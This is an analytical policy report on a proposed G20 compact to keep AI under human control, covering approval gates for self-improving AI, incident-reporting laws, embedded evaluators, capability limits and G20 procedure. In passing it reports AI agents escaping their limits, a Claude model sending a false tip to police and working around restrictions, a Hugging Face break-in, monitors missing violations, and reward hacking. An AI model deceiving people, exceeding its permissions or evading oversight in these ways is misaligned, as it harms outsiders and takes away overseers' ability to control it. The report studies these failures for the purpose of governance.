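Developers can't step in once a model has left their computers. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy and nobody can recall it. The same is true if someone steals the weights. A strict reading of "always" would therefore rule out publishing the weights of any model that people might one day need to stop. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report from Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in regulation, including safeguards for "irreversible release", a "power to stop", and controls on how companies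 train models and use them internally.

### Deciding what to build next

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the path to recursive self-improvement in stages. At first, people wrote all the code. Then they copied short snippets from chatbots, and later agents wrote whole files. Now agents run code and hand hours of work to other agents. In a possible future stage, agents would themselves build and train the models.

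A company could move through these stages without anybody deciding to give up control, because each one looks like a modest extension of the last. To keep their authority, people need fixed points at which work stops until someone approves it: before a large training run, before a new model starts helping with research, and before its release. They also need to understand what they are approving. If agents designed the training method and other agents tested it, the person approving it may have only an AI-written summary to rely on.

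Some of these points exist. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. People at Anthropic recently used their authority to postpone pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei promised a longer delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by then. He also acknowledged that AI could not yet build its successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to "in the near future".

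On 30 November, the day of Burnham's hearing, Amodei (2026) added a waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. This gives people two weeks to test a model before it can influence its successor. But Anthropic's older models can continue the same research during the wait, and the commitment allows the wait to end without a favourable verdict from the testers. The company also has to judge which research aims at capability and which at safety, and many experiments serve both. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends.

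Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Amodei's offer is nearly worthless. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the edge of a canyon, and the offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that the process would run through six more generations of models once it took off, in which case six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because people would lose the benefits. Whether 12 weeks is too little depends on what people could learn in that time, and with today's methods for checking alignment it is hard to be confident that they would learn enough.

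### Who are "we", and what does "always" mean?

In No 10's wording, AI does what "we" want and "we" can step in. "We" could mean users, developers or governments, who often want different things.

Users can direct an agent and stop it, but they can't see how the developer trained it, and some of them want help with crimes. If "we" meant users, a model that refused to help a hacker would count as out of control. Developers are the only group that can do all four things today, so a compact that left "we" undefined would in practice confirm the companies' control. Burnham seems to want more than that, since he said in No 10's release that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". But a government can't step in without access to the models and a legal power to stop them. The phrase "elected governments" would also be awkward in a G20 text, because China and Saudi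 Arabia are members.

In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, Marshall (2026) raises a wider concern that key decisions across society could pass from people to machines. This could happen even if every system had a working off switch, because people who depend on a system for enough decisions may be unable to do without it. The first guardrail covers control of particular systems, and Burnham has not explained how far beyond that he intends to go.

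The word "always" is just as open to interpretation. Suppose agents at an AI company discover a better way to train models. They test it on a small model, write the code for a full-scale run and are ready to start it.

On the loosest reading, people only have to keep the ability to intervene. The agents could start the run on their own, and people could find out the next morning, as long as someone was able to stop it. This reading would forbid only systems that nobody could stop, so it would permit almost everything that companies do now, and even full recursive self-improvement with an off switch.

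Burnham might instead mean that a person approves each stage. The agents could then do the research and prepare the run, but they would have to wait for permission to start it. How strict this is depends on the size of a stage. A company starts few full-scale training runs in a year, and senior staff could examine each one at length. Approving every experiment would take far more people. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 or so agents made one request a day and each review took five minutes, the reviews would occupy over 300 people full time.

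On the strictest plausible reading, AI may not run AI development at all. People could still use agents as tools to write code or analyse results, but a person would have to choose the questions and direct the work. In the invented case, the agents would already have broken this rule when they pursued the new method on their own initiative. Anthropic might have broken it too, since it counted AI as leading 26% of its research and development in August, but negotiators would have to define "leading" before they could tell.

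Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported in June that Anthropic wanted AI labs, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. This would allow automation to continue up to a threshold, but the labs would have to agree beforehand on how to recognise it.

Approval at a few major stages seems closest to what Burnham has in mind. He worries about development that involves "little or no human at all", which the loosest reading would allow, and his warm praise of AI's benefits suggests that he doesn't want companies to give up most of their tools. But this is an inference, and the formal sentence, that humans must "retain control", fits the loosest reading at least as well. Governments that want few restrictions will probably prefer that reading.

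"Always" also leaves open whether a single lapse would break the principle. OpenAI's agents escaped their limits in July, and AISI's testers lost control of theirs the same month. If one lapse is enough, developers and the British government's own institute have already broken it. A workable rule would probably have to specify how quickly people must regain control and how much harm an agent may be able to do before then.

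### How existing rules put it

Drafters of a compact could start from Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, which is the closest existing law. It requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or something similar. Article 14 is similar to Burnham's first guardrail but more detailed.

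Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Parliament research service's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October, gives 2 December 2027 as the date for high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The EU postponed both dates this year, partly because the technical standards were late. The earlier date now falls just after the Manchester summit, so G20 leaders will not have seen Article 14 in force when they meet. Whether the article applies also depends on how people use a system. It would cover a model that screens job applicants, but not the same model when its developer uses it to design a successor.

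Microsoft's 37-page draft code of September 2026 covers the behaviour of the company's own models and aims to keep people in "meaningful control" of superintelligence (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). Its main provisions are that a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Microsoft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. The company had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to apply a revised version from 2027.

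Anthropic already trains its Claude models on a constitution that it published in January. When Claude's aims conflict, the company wants it generally to put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that its models may have flawed values without anyone realising it, and people need to be able to correct them. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage work or resist shutdown to get its way. If the people instructing Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say, and elected governments have no such role.

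Both companies are asking their models to cooperate with human control, which works only as well as the training does. A model with badly flawed values may also have flawed views about shutdown. OpenAI's Control Room should work whether or not a model cooperates, but only on OpenAI's research computers and only after somebody has noticed a problem. A serious standard for human control would need both approaches, and it would need to apply while companies are building new models, which Article 14 does not.

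### When approval becomes a formality

Oversight can fail when people trust a machine's output too readily. This tendency is called automation bias, and Article 14 includes a duty to help overseers stay aware of it. Experiments have shown it for decades. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid monitored less well than those without it. They missed events the aid failed to point out, and they followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

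Experts can also be misled by wrong suggestions from AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

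Approving a training run is not much like reading a scan, so the size of the effect may not be the same. But conditions are worse in some respects, because a radiologist can look at the scan and form an independent opinion, while a manager at an AI company may have no practical way to assess the agents' work without help from other agents. The manager will also usually be right to approve, which is how people get into the habit of approving without checking.

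Better procedures can reduce the problem. Companies can limit approvals to a few important decisions and have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. They can also insert known faults into the work and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports use a similar test, with software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. A compact could call for companies to report these catch rates, which would be much better evidence of control than a record that somebody had approved every stage.

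### The people in control

If all of this worked, AI would do exactly what the people in control of it wanted, and some people want terrible things. An official could order obedient agents to spy on opponents, and a small group might use them to seize power. In the past, such plans needed the help of many soldiers and clerks, some of whom refused, but perfect control of AI would remove that obstacle.

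Burnham's fourth guardrail, which would keep AI out of the hands of "bad actors", is only a partial answer because it assumes that those who already have the technology are good ones. Anthropic's constitution goes further and tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But it also tells Claude not to resist retraining, so a corrupt developer could train the refusal away. A model that resisted would have escaped human control in the way Burnham fears.

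Nobody has solved this problem by changing the model alone. Protection has to come from other people who can find out what the controllers are doing and stop them: employees who speak up, inspectors, courts and voters. Burnham's second and third guardrails, on openness and independent checks, would give some of those people the information they need. If negotiators agreed to the principle of human control but dropped those two guardrails as too intrusive, the compact would do little about this danger and might make it worse.

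## What would an agreement ask of AI companies, and do they accept it?

Burnham's other three guardrails would have AI companies report incidents quickly, let independent experts check their work, and keep their models away from people who would use them to do harm. California and the EU already require parts of this, and New York and Illinois soon will. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further on independent checks than any law now in force requires, though on terms they agreed to themselves. By 5 December, none of the leading developers appeared to have publicly accepted or rejected Burnham's list.

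At the hearing, Byrne asked Burnham whether the companies would accept an agreement, given that Anthropic had just redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham answered that he had been talking to the leading labs and that some people there thought intervention was needed, which falls short of agreeing to these particular interventions.

### Openness and quick reports

The Prime Minister's Office asked developers to be "open about what they know and quick to report incidents", but Burnham did not define an incident, set a deadline or name anyone to receive the reports.

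Some of this openness already exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The paper is probably the source of the Anthropic figures in AISI's letter. But Anthropic chose what to measure and can stop publishing at any time.

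Incident reporting is a better subject for a rule, and three laws cover it. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027, after legislators rewrote an earlier, broader version to follow California's wording closely. The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, adds deadlines for reporting incidents.

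| Law | What counts as a reportable incident | When the report is due |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with or theft of its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
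| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same as California | 72 hours after the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened |
| EU, AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; under the code, between 2 and 15 days after the developer becomes aware, depending on the harm |

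New York has the tightest general deadline, but the definitions matter more. Nearly everything in the middle column is harm that has already happened, and California counts a single incident as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The one clear exception is California's category for a model that deceives its developer, which can apply when nobody has been hurt.

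Burnham also wants the public to be informed, but California's law does little to achieve that. Companies report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps the reports out of public records and publishes an anonymised summary once a year.

OpenAI supports a common system in principle. On 21 September, ten weeks before Burnham's hearing, its post *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared incident-reporting protocols. OpenAI also wanted the United States to lead the work.

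### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam. Anthropic described this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which also covers other cases of Claude acting on real websites when it should not have. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

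Very likely, none of the three laws would have required a report. The tip meets none of the criteria in California's law, because nobody died or was hurt, there was no catastrophe, and the model deceived the police, while the law covers only deception of the developer. Haiku 4.5 may not even count as a "frontier model" under the law, which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic has not published a figure for Haiku.

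New York's law was not yet in force, and its definition would have led to the same answer. The version that legislators first passed in 2025 comes closer to covering this case because it included a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, but only if the behaviour was evidence of a greater risk of mass harm. One tip that landed in a spam folder is unlikely to meet that condition, although the wider pattern Anthropic found, of Claude working around restrictions when it should have stopped, might. In Europe, a false accusation against a real person could conceivably fall under fundamental rights if the police acted on it, but in this case they did not.

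If the police had instead believed the tip and injured somebody during an arrest, that would probably count in California as loss of control causing bodily injury, provided Haiku 4.5 is covered. This example uses round dates, with the tip on 15 July and Anthropic discovering it on 15 September. California would have required a report by 30 September, 77 days after the tip. New York's 72-hour limit would have required one by 18 September, 65 days after the tip. The EU code allows 15 days for serious harm to health, so its deadline would have been 30 September, the same as California's.

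Almost all of the delay in reporting comes before the company discovers the incident, and under all three laws the deadline is counted only from when the company knows. Tightening it from 15 days to three would have saved 12 days out of 77. Worse, a company that monitors its agents poorly has less to report, so its reports will make it look safer than a company that monitors them well. OpenAI learned of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face only because the victim told it.

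An agreement could deal with some of this by asking companies to report when an incident happened as well as when they discovered it, so that regulators could see how long detection took. It could also cover near misses, as aviation authorities do. Companies would reasonably object that they can't report every oddity, since Anthropic's monitor flagged around 100,000 transcripts. A workable rule might be to report any unauthorised action by a model that reaches a person or organisation outside the company. That would include non-fatal incidents such as the Philadelphia tip, the Hugging Face break-in and the 19 actions in AISI's own incident.

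### Independent checks

Burnham wants independent experts to check on developers, perhaps from inside the companies. He left open who would choose and pay them, and what would happen if they found something wrong.

The most advanced arrangement so far is METR's at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* adds that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions.

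Anthropic wants its evaluators to be expert and independent and, among other conditions, to hold no shares in the company. It also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and narrower rights to publish. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, pointed out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

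The arrangement partly worked in its first big test. Anthropic made heavy redactions, but METR had kept the right to disclose them and to state whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That right is worth copying into any agreement, because without it readers could not have told a well-supported report from one missing its main evidence.

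OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. With four assessors, it is less likely that all of them will miss the same thing. But an agreed scope may leave out a question that later proves important, and a finding about a new model is much less useful if it appears after the model is already in use.

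Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because bank examiners work for a regulator, which can order a bank to change its practices. METR is a nonprofit that Anthropic invited in and could presumably ask to leave. METR can embarrass the company but has no power to stop it from training or releasing a model.

An Illinois law signed in July will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Companies will not be able to opt out if they fall out with the auditor. But an auditor who comes once a year will probably see less than one who works inside the company, and 2028 is a long way off at the present rate of AI progress.

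Ideally a compact would combine the Illinois duty with METR's access. It would also need a body to receive the redacted evidence. Anthropic has a fair point that details of its training could help rivals move faster, but that is a much stronger reason to keep them out of a public report than to keep them from a government body that can hold secrets. AISI would be a natural candidate in Britain, if companies agreed to show it their work or Parliament required them to.

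### Models that stay inside the company

The hardest models to check are those a company uses internally before release or never releases. Product regulation usually starts when somebody sells or supplies a product, and the EU's duties apply to models that companies put on the European market. But a model that helps design its successor can do what Burnham fears most even if it has no customers.

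Outsiders may not know that such a model exists. The company's staff see its test results first, and those results are hard to separate from the training methods the company most wants to hide. Anthropic redacted this kind of material from METR's report. Giving more people access also creates more ways for secrets or model weights to leak, so companies have a security reason to limit how many people have it.

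Timing audits is also difficult. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable, but an annual audit might not happen until eleven months later. If Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, about as much changes between yearly audits as used to change in two years.

California already requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Companies write the summaries themselves, and nobody outside has to confirm them.

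Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants legislation to go further. His outline of 30 November has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. If the embedded evaluators had the same access that METR has at Anthropic, they would see models before release, when Burnham's "potentially embedded" experts would be most useful. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators is more definite than the Prime Minister's.

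### Public benefit and bad actors

Burnham's fourth guardrail, that AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors, is the vaguest. He did not say who counts as a bad actor or who would decide. He also did not explain what a developer should do about a model that is useful for both medicine and weapons, as a model that is good at virology may be.

The closest existing rules for the second half are those for banks, which must identify their customers, watch for suspicious activity and report it. An AI company could do the same for its most dangerous capabilities, giving full access to a hospital or security team it has vetted and a restricted version to everyone else. Anthropic did something like this when it gave a small number of organisations, including AISI, early access to its Mythos models.

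This approach would require companies to collect more information about their users, and a small laboratory in a poor country might struggle to prove that it was respectable. Somebody would also have to judge which governments were good actors, which would probably be awkward for the G20. And the approach cannot apply to models whose weights anyone can download.

No comparable rule exists for building AI for science and medicine, and it is hard to see how one could. Governments can pay for useful research or provide resources for it. SB 53 contains a small example, a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute that researchers outside the big companies could use. But an agreement about how AI companies behave can do little more than encourage this kind of government spending.

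### Limits on how capable AI may become

On the day of Burnham's hearing, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) sets out their two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a company that wants to pass a threshold must first show that it has enough safeguards. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

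Any such limit needs a measure of capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Suppose a test passage has *N* pieces of text, and the model gives the correct ones the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_*N* as it reads along. Then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_*N*) / *N*, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gave the right piece a probability of one in eight every time would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a company would limit capability by agreeing to a minimum perplexity. For a fair comparison, all companies would have to use the same text and divide it into pieces in the same way.

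Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for this measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's scores. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. A METR employee he quotes was unsure it was the right one, but thought it much better than counting computing power, because companies are getting more out of the same amount of computing.

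On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

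One problem is that limiting loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies measure loss after pretraining, when a model has only learned to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns to write code and solve scientific problems by practising tasks and getting rewarded for doing them well. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. And a company that had reached the limit would have a reason to put its effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover.

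The last point is the most serious for safety, because in reinforcement learning a model can learn to earn its reward by cheating. A badly chosen limit might therefore push companies towards training that is harder to trust. Pachocki had allowed for other measurements alongside loss, and Kaplan presented his objections as problems to fix, so they disagree less than it may seem.

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called Altman and Brockman's proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, because they did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty, and no company can break the rule until someone sets a number. But a limit that changes can still constrain companies. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If monitoring by AI had to be dependable before companies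 could continue, a strict threshold might stop them now, because Astra missed many violations when AISI tested it as a monitor.

As far as the published texts show, none of this was a response to Burnham. OpenAI's statement came out on the same day as his but built on earlier proposals, including Altman's call for shared standards at the UN Security Council in September. Kaplan was writing to Pachocki. Amodei's outline continued an essay from September and is meant mainly for American legislators, although Burnham had spoken to him two days before it appeared. The companies and the Prime Minister are asking for similar things at the same time, partly because of his conversations with them.

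Kaplan came close to Burnham's central idea. He wrote that, given how little anybody knows about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". By the readings in the previous section, this requirement is stricter than keeping an off switch and looser than having a person direct all the work.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles brought AI leaders together in September at Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland, and asked them to keep the technology under human control. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, then privately drafted ten principles with them. It published these as the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December, and the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace to mark the publication. Burnham, who had mentioned the King's work to MPs four days earlier, attended. The drafting began well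 before Burnham's call, so this too is a parallel effort.

It is unclear whether any company signed the Principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC for a list of "signatories" that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. But the publisher's own announcement, Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), names these companies and Amazon only as having people among the contributors. In the same announcement, OpenAI's George Osborne, a former Chancellor of the Exchequer, "welcomed" the Principles on the company's behalf. Helping to draft the Principles and welcoming them are both weaker than signing them, so "backed" is a safer word than "signed".

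The Principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and call for prudence at the frontier as a matter of common sense. They also say that AI must serve people and the environment, and that those with power over it should be accountable for it. The other principles include sharing AI's benefits and burdens fairly, and using it to create fulfilling work and widen access to education (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*).

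Each principle also comes with more specific practical implications. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), drawing on Politico, gives an example: when AI plays a part in very serious decisions about health, justice, education or security, those affected should have a person to appeal to. A court could apply such a rule, but it concerns how organisations use AI on the public and has little to do with how companies build it.

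The fifth heading, which requires human accountability "where stakes are ultimate", is the most important for Burnham's purposes. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press report, presented this as a principle that humans must always be in control of the technology. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) was closer to the text, saying that humans keep responsibility for the decisions with the greatest consequences. Accountability does not guarantee control, because a company's directors can be accountable for an AI system that nobody is able to stop.

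None of the ten headings mentions incident reports or independent checks, so a company could accept all ten and still refuse every outside inspection. Under one heading, AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", but that describes the AI system, while Burnham's second guardrail is about the candour of the people who make it.

Nothing enforces the Principles. LaCasse thought it unclear whether they were binding, but Ditchley wrote that their aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. Thesis9 found no penalties and no body to check compliance. Their value is that campaigners and MPs can later quote them back at the companies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about AI risk, welcomed the Principles but told the BBC that companies could not go on acting as though they alone decide what happens.

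### Do the companies favour rules that suit them?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accuses Amodei of a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Karpf agrees that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, with two profitable quarters behind it and a stock-market flotation ahead. Even if Amodei's worry is sincere, Karpf argues, the leader of the field should not decide how fast everyone may go.

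Slowing AI development tends to keep the leading companies ahead. Costly duties can also help large companies, which can afford a compliance department when a new rival can't. And companies can choose measures that suit them. A limit on pretraining loss, for instance, would most restrict the company that is best at pretraining and leave more room for one whose strength is reinforcement learning.

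In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported well-considered regulation even when people accused it of hype, doomerism or regulatory capture. His broader defence is what he calls a race to the top, in which a company that behaves well attracts better staff and its rivals have to copy it. He admits that this works best for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up the field.

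The companies can also point to things they have given up. OpenAI says its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published loss curves that rivals would like to see. The burden on small firms is less of a worry than it sounds, because California and New York impose their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

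A company can profit from a rule that the public also needs, so its motives are a poor guide to whether the rule is good. A more useful test is whether companies accept the parts of an agreement that reduce their control: inspectors they did not choose, evidence they cannot redact, and outside orders to stop. Amodei accepts some of this in principle in his outline. But on the day the King launched his Principles, Anthropic refused to show a committee of MPs what it had cut from METR's report.

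## Can the G20 produce such an agreement?

The G20 can very probably agree to a sentence about human control, since it has already agreed to one that comes close. At Osaka in June 2019, its leaders welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's, under which those who build and use AI should put in place safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". Donald Trump was US President then too, and China took part. Few people outside the field remember the text, and there is little sign that it changed how companies build frontier models. Burnham needs a text that makes governments and companies act differently, which is harder to get.

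### How a G20 text is made

The G20 has 21 members: 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It has no founding treaty, headquarters or permanent staff, so the country holding the presidency chooses the year's priorities, chairs the meetings, invites the guests and writes the first drafts. Working groups of officials negotiate on subjects such as the digital economy, and ministers adopt some of what they produce. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, do most of the work on the leaders' declaration. The presidency circulates a draft, governments send in their changes, and the sherpas negotiate the disputed phrases, often through the last nights before the summit.

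Writing the first draft is an advantage, and the United States has used it this year. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, and Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, hosted the first in a series of sessions leading up to the Miami summit. Unusually for a meeting of governments, Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were due to attend in person and Elon Musk by video. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* predicted that other countries would spend three months negotiating against the position the United States set out that week. On 2 September the ministers, including China's, issued a consensus statement, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* reported the statement as a success for the United States. Next year Britain will write the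 drafts and choose the guests.

The G20 adopts texts by consensus, which normally gives every member a veto over every phrase, but presidencies have found ways around this. In the 2017 Hamburg declaration, the other members called the Paris climate agreement irreversible, alongside a passage noting that the United States was withdrawing from it. In November 2025, the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit and insisted that the leaders could not issue a declaration in its absence. Those who attended adopted one anyway, although Argentina refused to endorse it. Burnham could therefore probably get a text adopted in Manchester even if a large member objected. But a government that rejected the text would be unlikely to feel obliged to follow it. This would be a particular problem if the United States objected, because most frontier developers are American.

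Even a G20 declaration that every member accepts is only a political commitment. A treaty binds governments under international law, but most have to ratify it at home first. A British government has to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and an American president generally needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A G20 declaration needs no ratification, and a government that later ignores it risks embarrassment but no legal claim. Leaders can revise a declaration every year as AI changes, without waiting for the Senate. But the next government can also drop it easily.

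### The timetable

AISI's proposed standards are due before the G20's leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Britain takes over the presidency around the same time.

The exact date of the handover is unclear. By custom a new presidency starts on 1 December, but this year the American summit was still two weeks away on that date. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of an analysis by Politico, reports that Burnham will take over "later this month", while the Prime Minister's Office wrote that Britain would take on the presidency "next year". Both could be right if Trump hands over in Miami and Britain's term starts on 1 January. There is a precedent for such a gap. India's prime minister passed the gavel to Brazil's president in September 2023, but India kept the presidency until the end of November. Either way, the United States controls the text of the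 Miami agreement, and Britain can only propose what goes into it.

AISI did not appear to have published its proposals by 5 December, nine days before the Miami summit. Other governments would have time to read the proposals before then, but not to negotiate over them. No 10 promised the standards "for discussion", so governments will probably only begin considering them in Miami.

Two recent posts by the AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest what the standards might contain. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) followed up Burnham's commitment at the UN to principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI wrote that AI had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. It plans to work out good technical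 practice with developers first, which "could later inform formal technical standards", and said it was not seeking to mandate requirements. If the G20 proposals follow the same approach, they will be voluntary.

The second post, the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), came out on 2 December, two days after Burnham's hearing. It introduces monitorability, which is how well people can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. This closely matches Burnham's first guardrail. AISI acknowledged that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

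This makes a good standard hard to write. Suppose the G20 agreed that a developer's monitors must catch 90% of planted violations. The figure would be easy to understand and test, but nobody knows whether 90% is enough, and the right test might be different by the time the leaders met. A duty to report the catch rate, with no pass mark, would last longer, and governments would find it easier to accept because it obliges nobody to stop.

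AI agents could become much more capable between the G20 summits in Miami and Manchester, which are about eleven months apart. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, cite a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the length of software tasks agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months. If the trend holds, agents will handle tasks three to nearly seven times as long by the Manchester summit. Leaders would then be adopting standards that officials had drafted with much weaker models in mind.

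Burnham seems to understand this, since he conceded at the hearing that the world could not wait for the summit before acting. Barker thought, judging by Burnham's first four months in office, that his timetable could shift dramatically. The presidency would let him move faster. Saudi Arabia called an emergency video summit over Covid in March 2020, and the G20's leaders met twice in 2009. Britain could also ask ministers to adopt the reporting and testing parts by the summer and leave the harder questions to the leaders. So far Burnham has announced neither an extra summit nor a request to ministers.

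### The 2009 precedent

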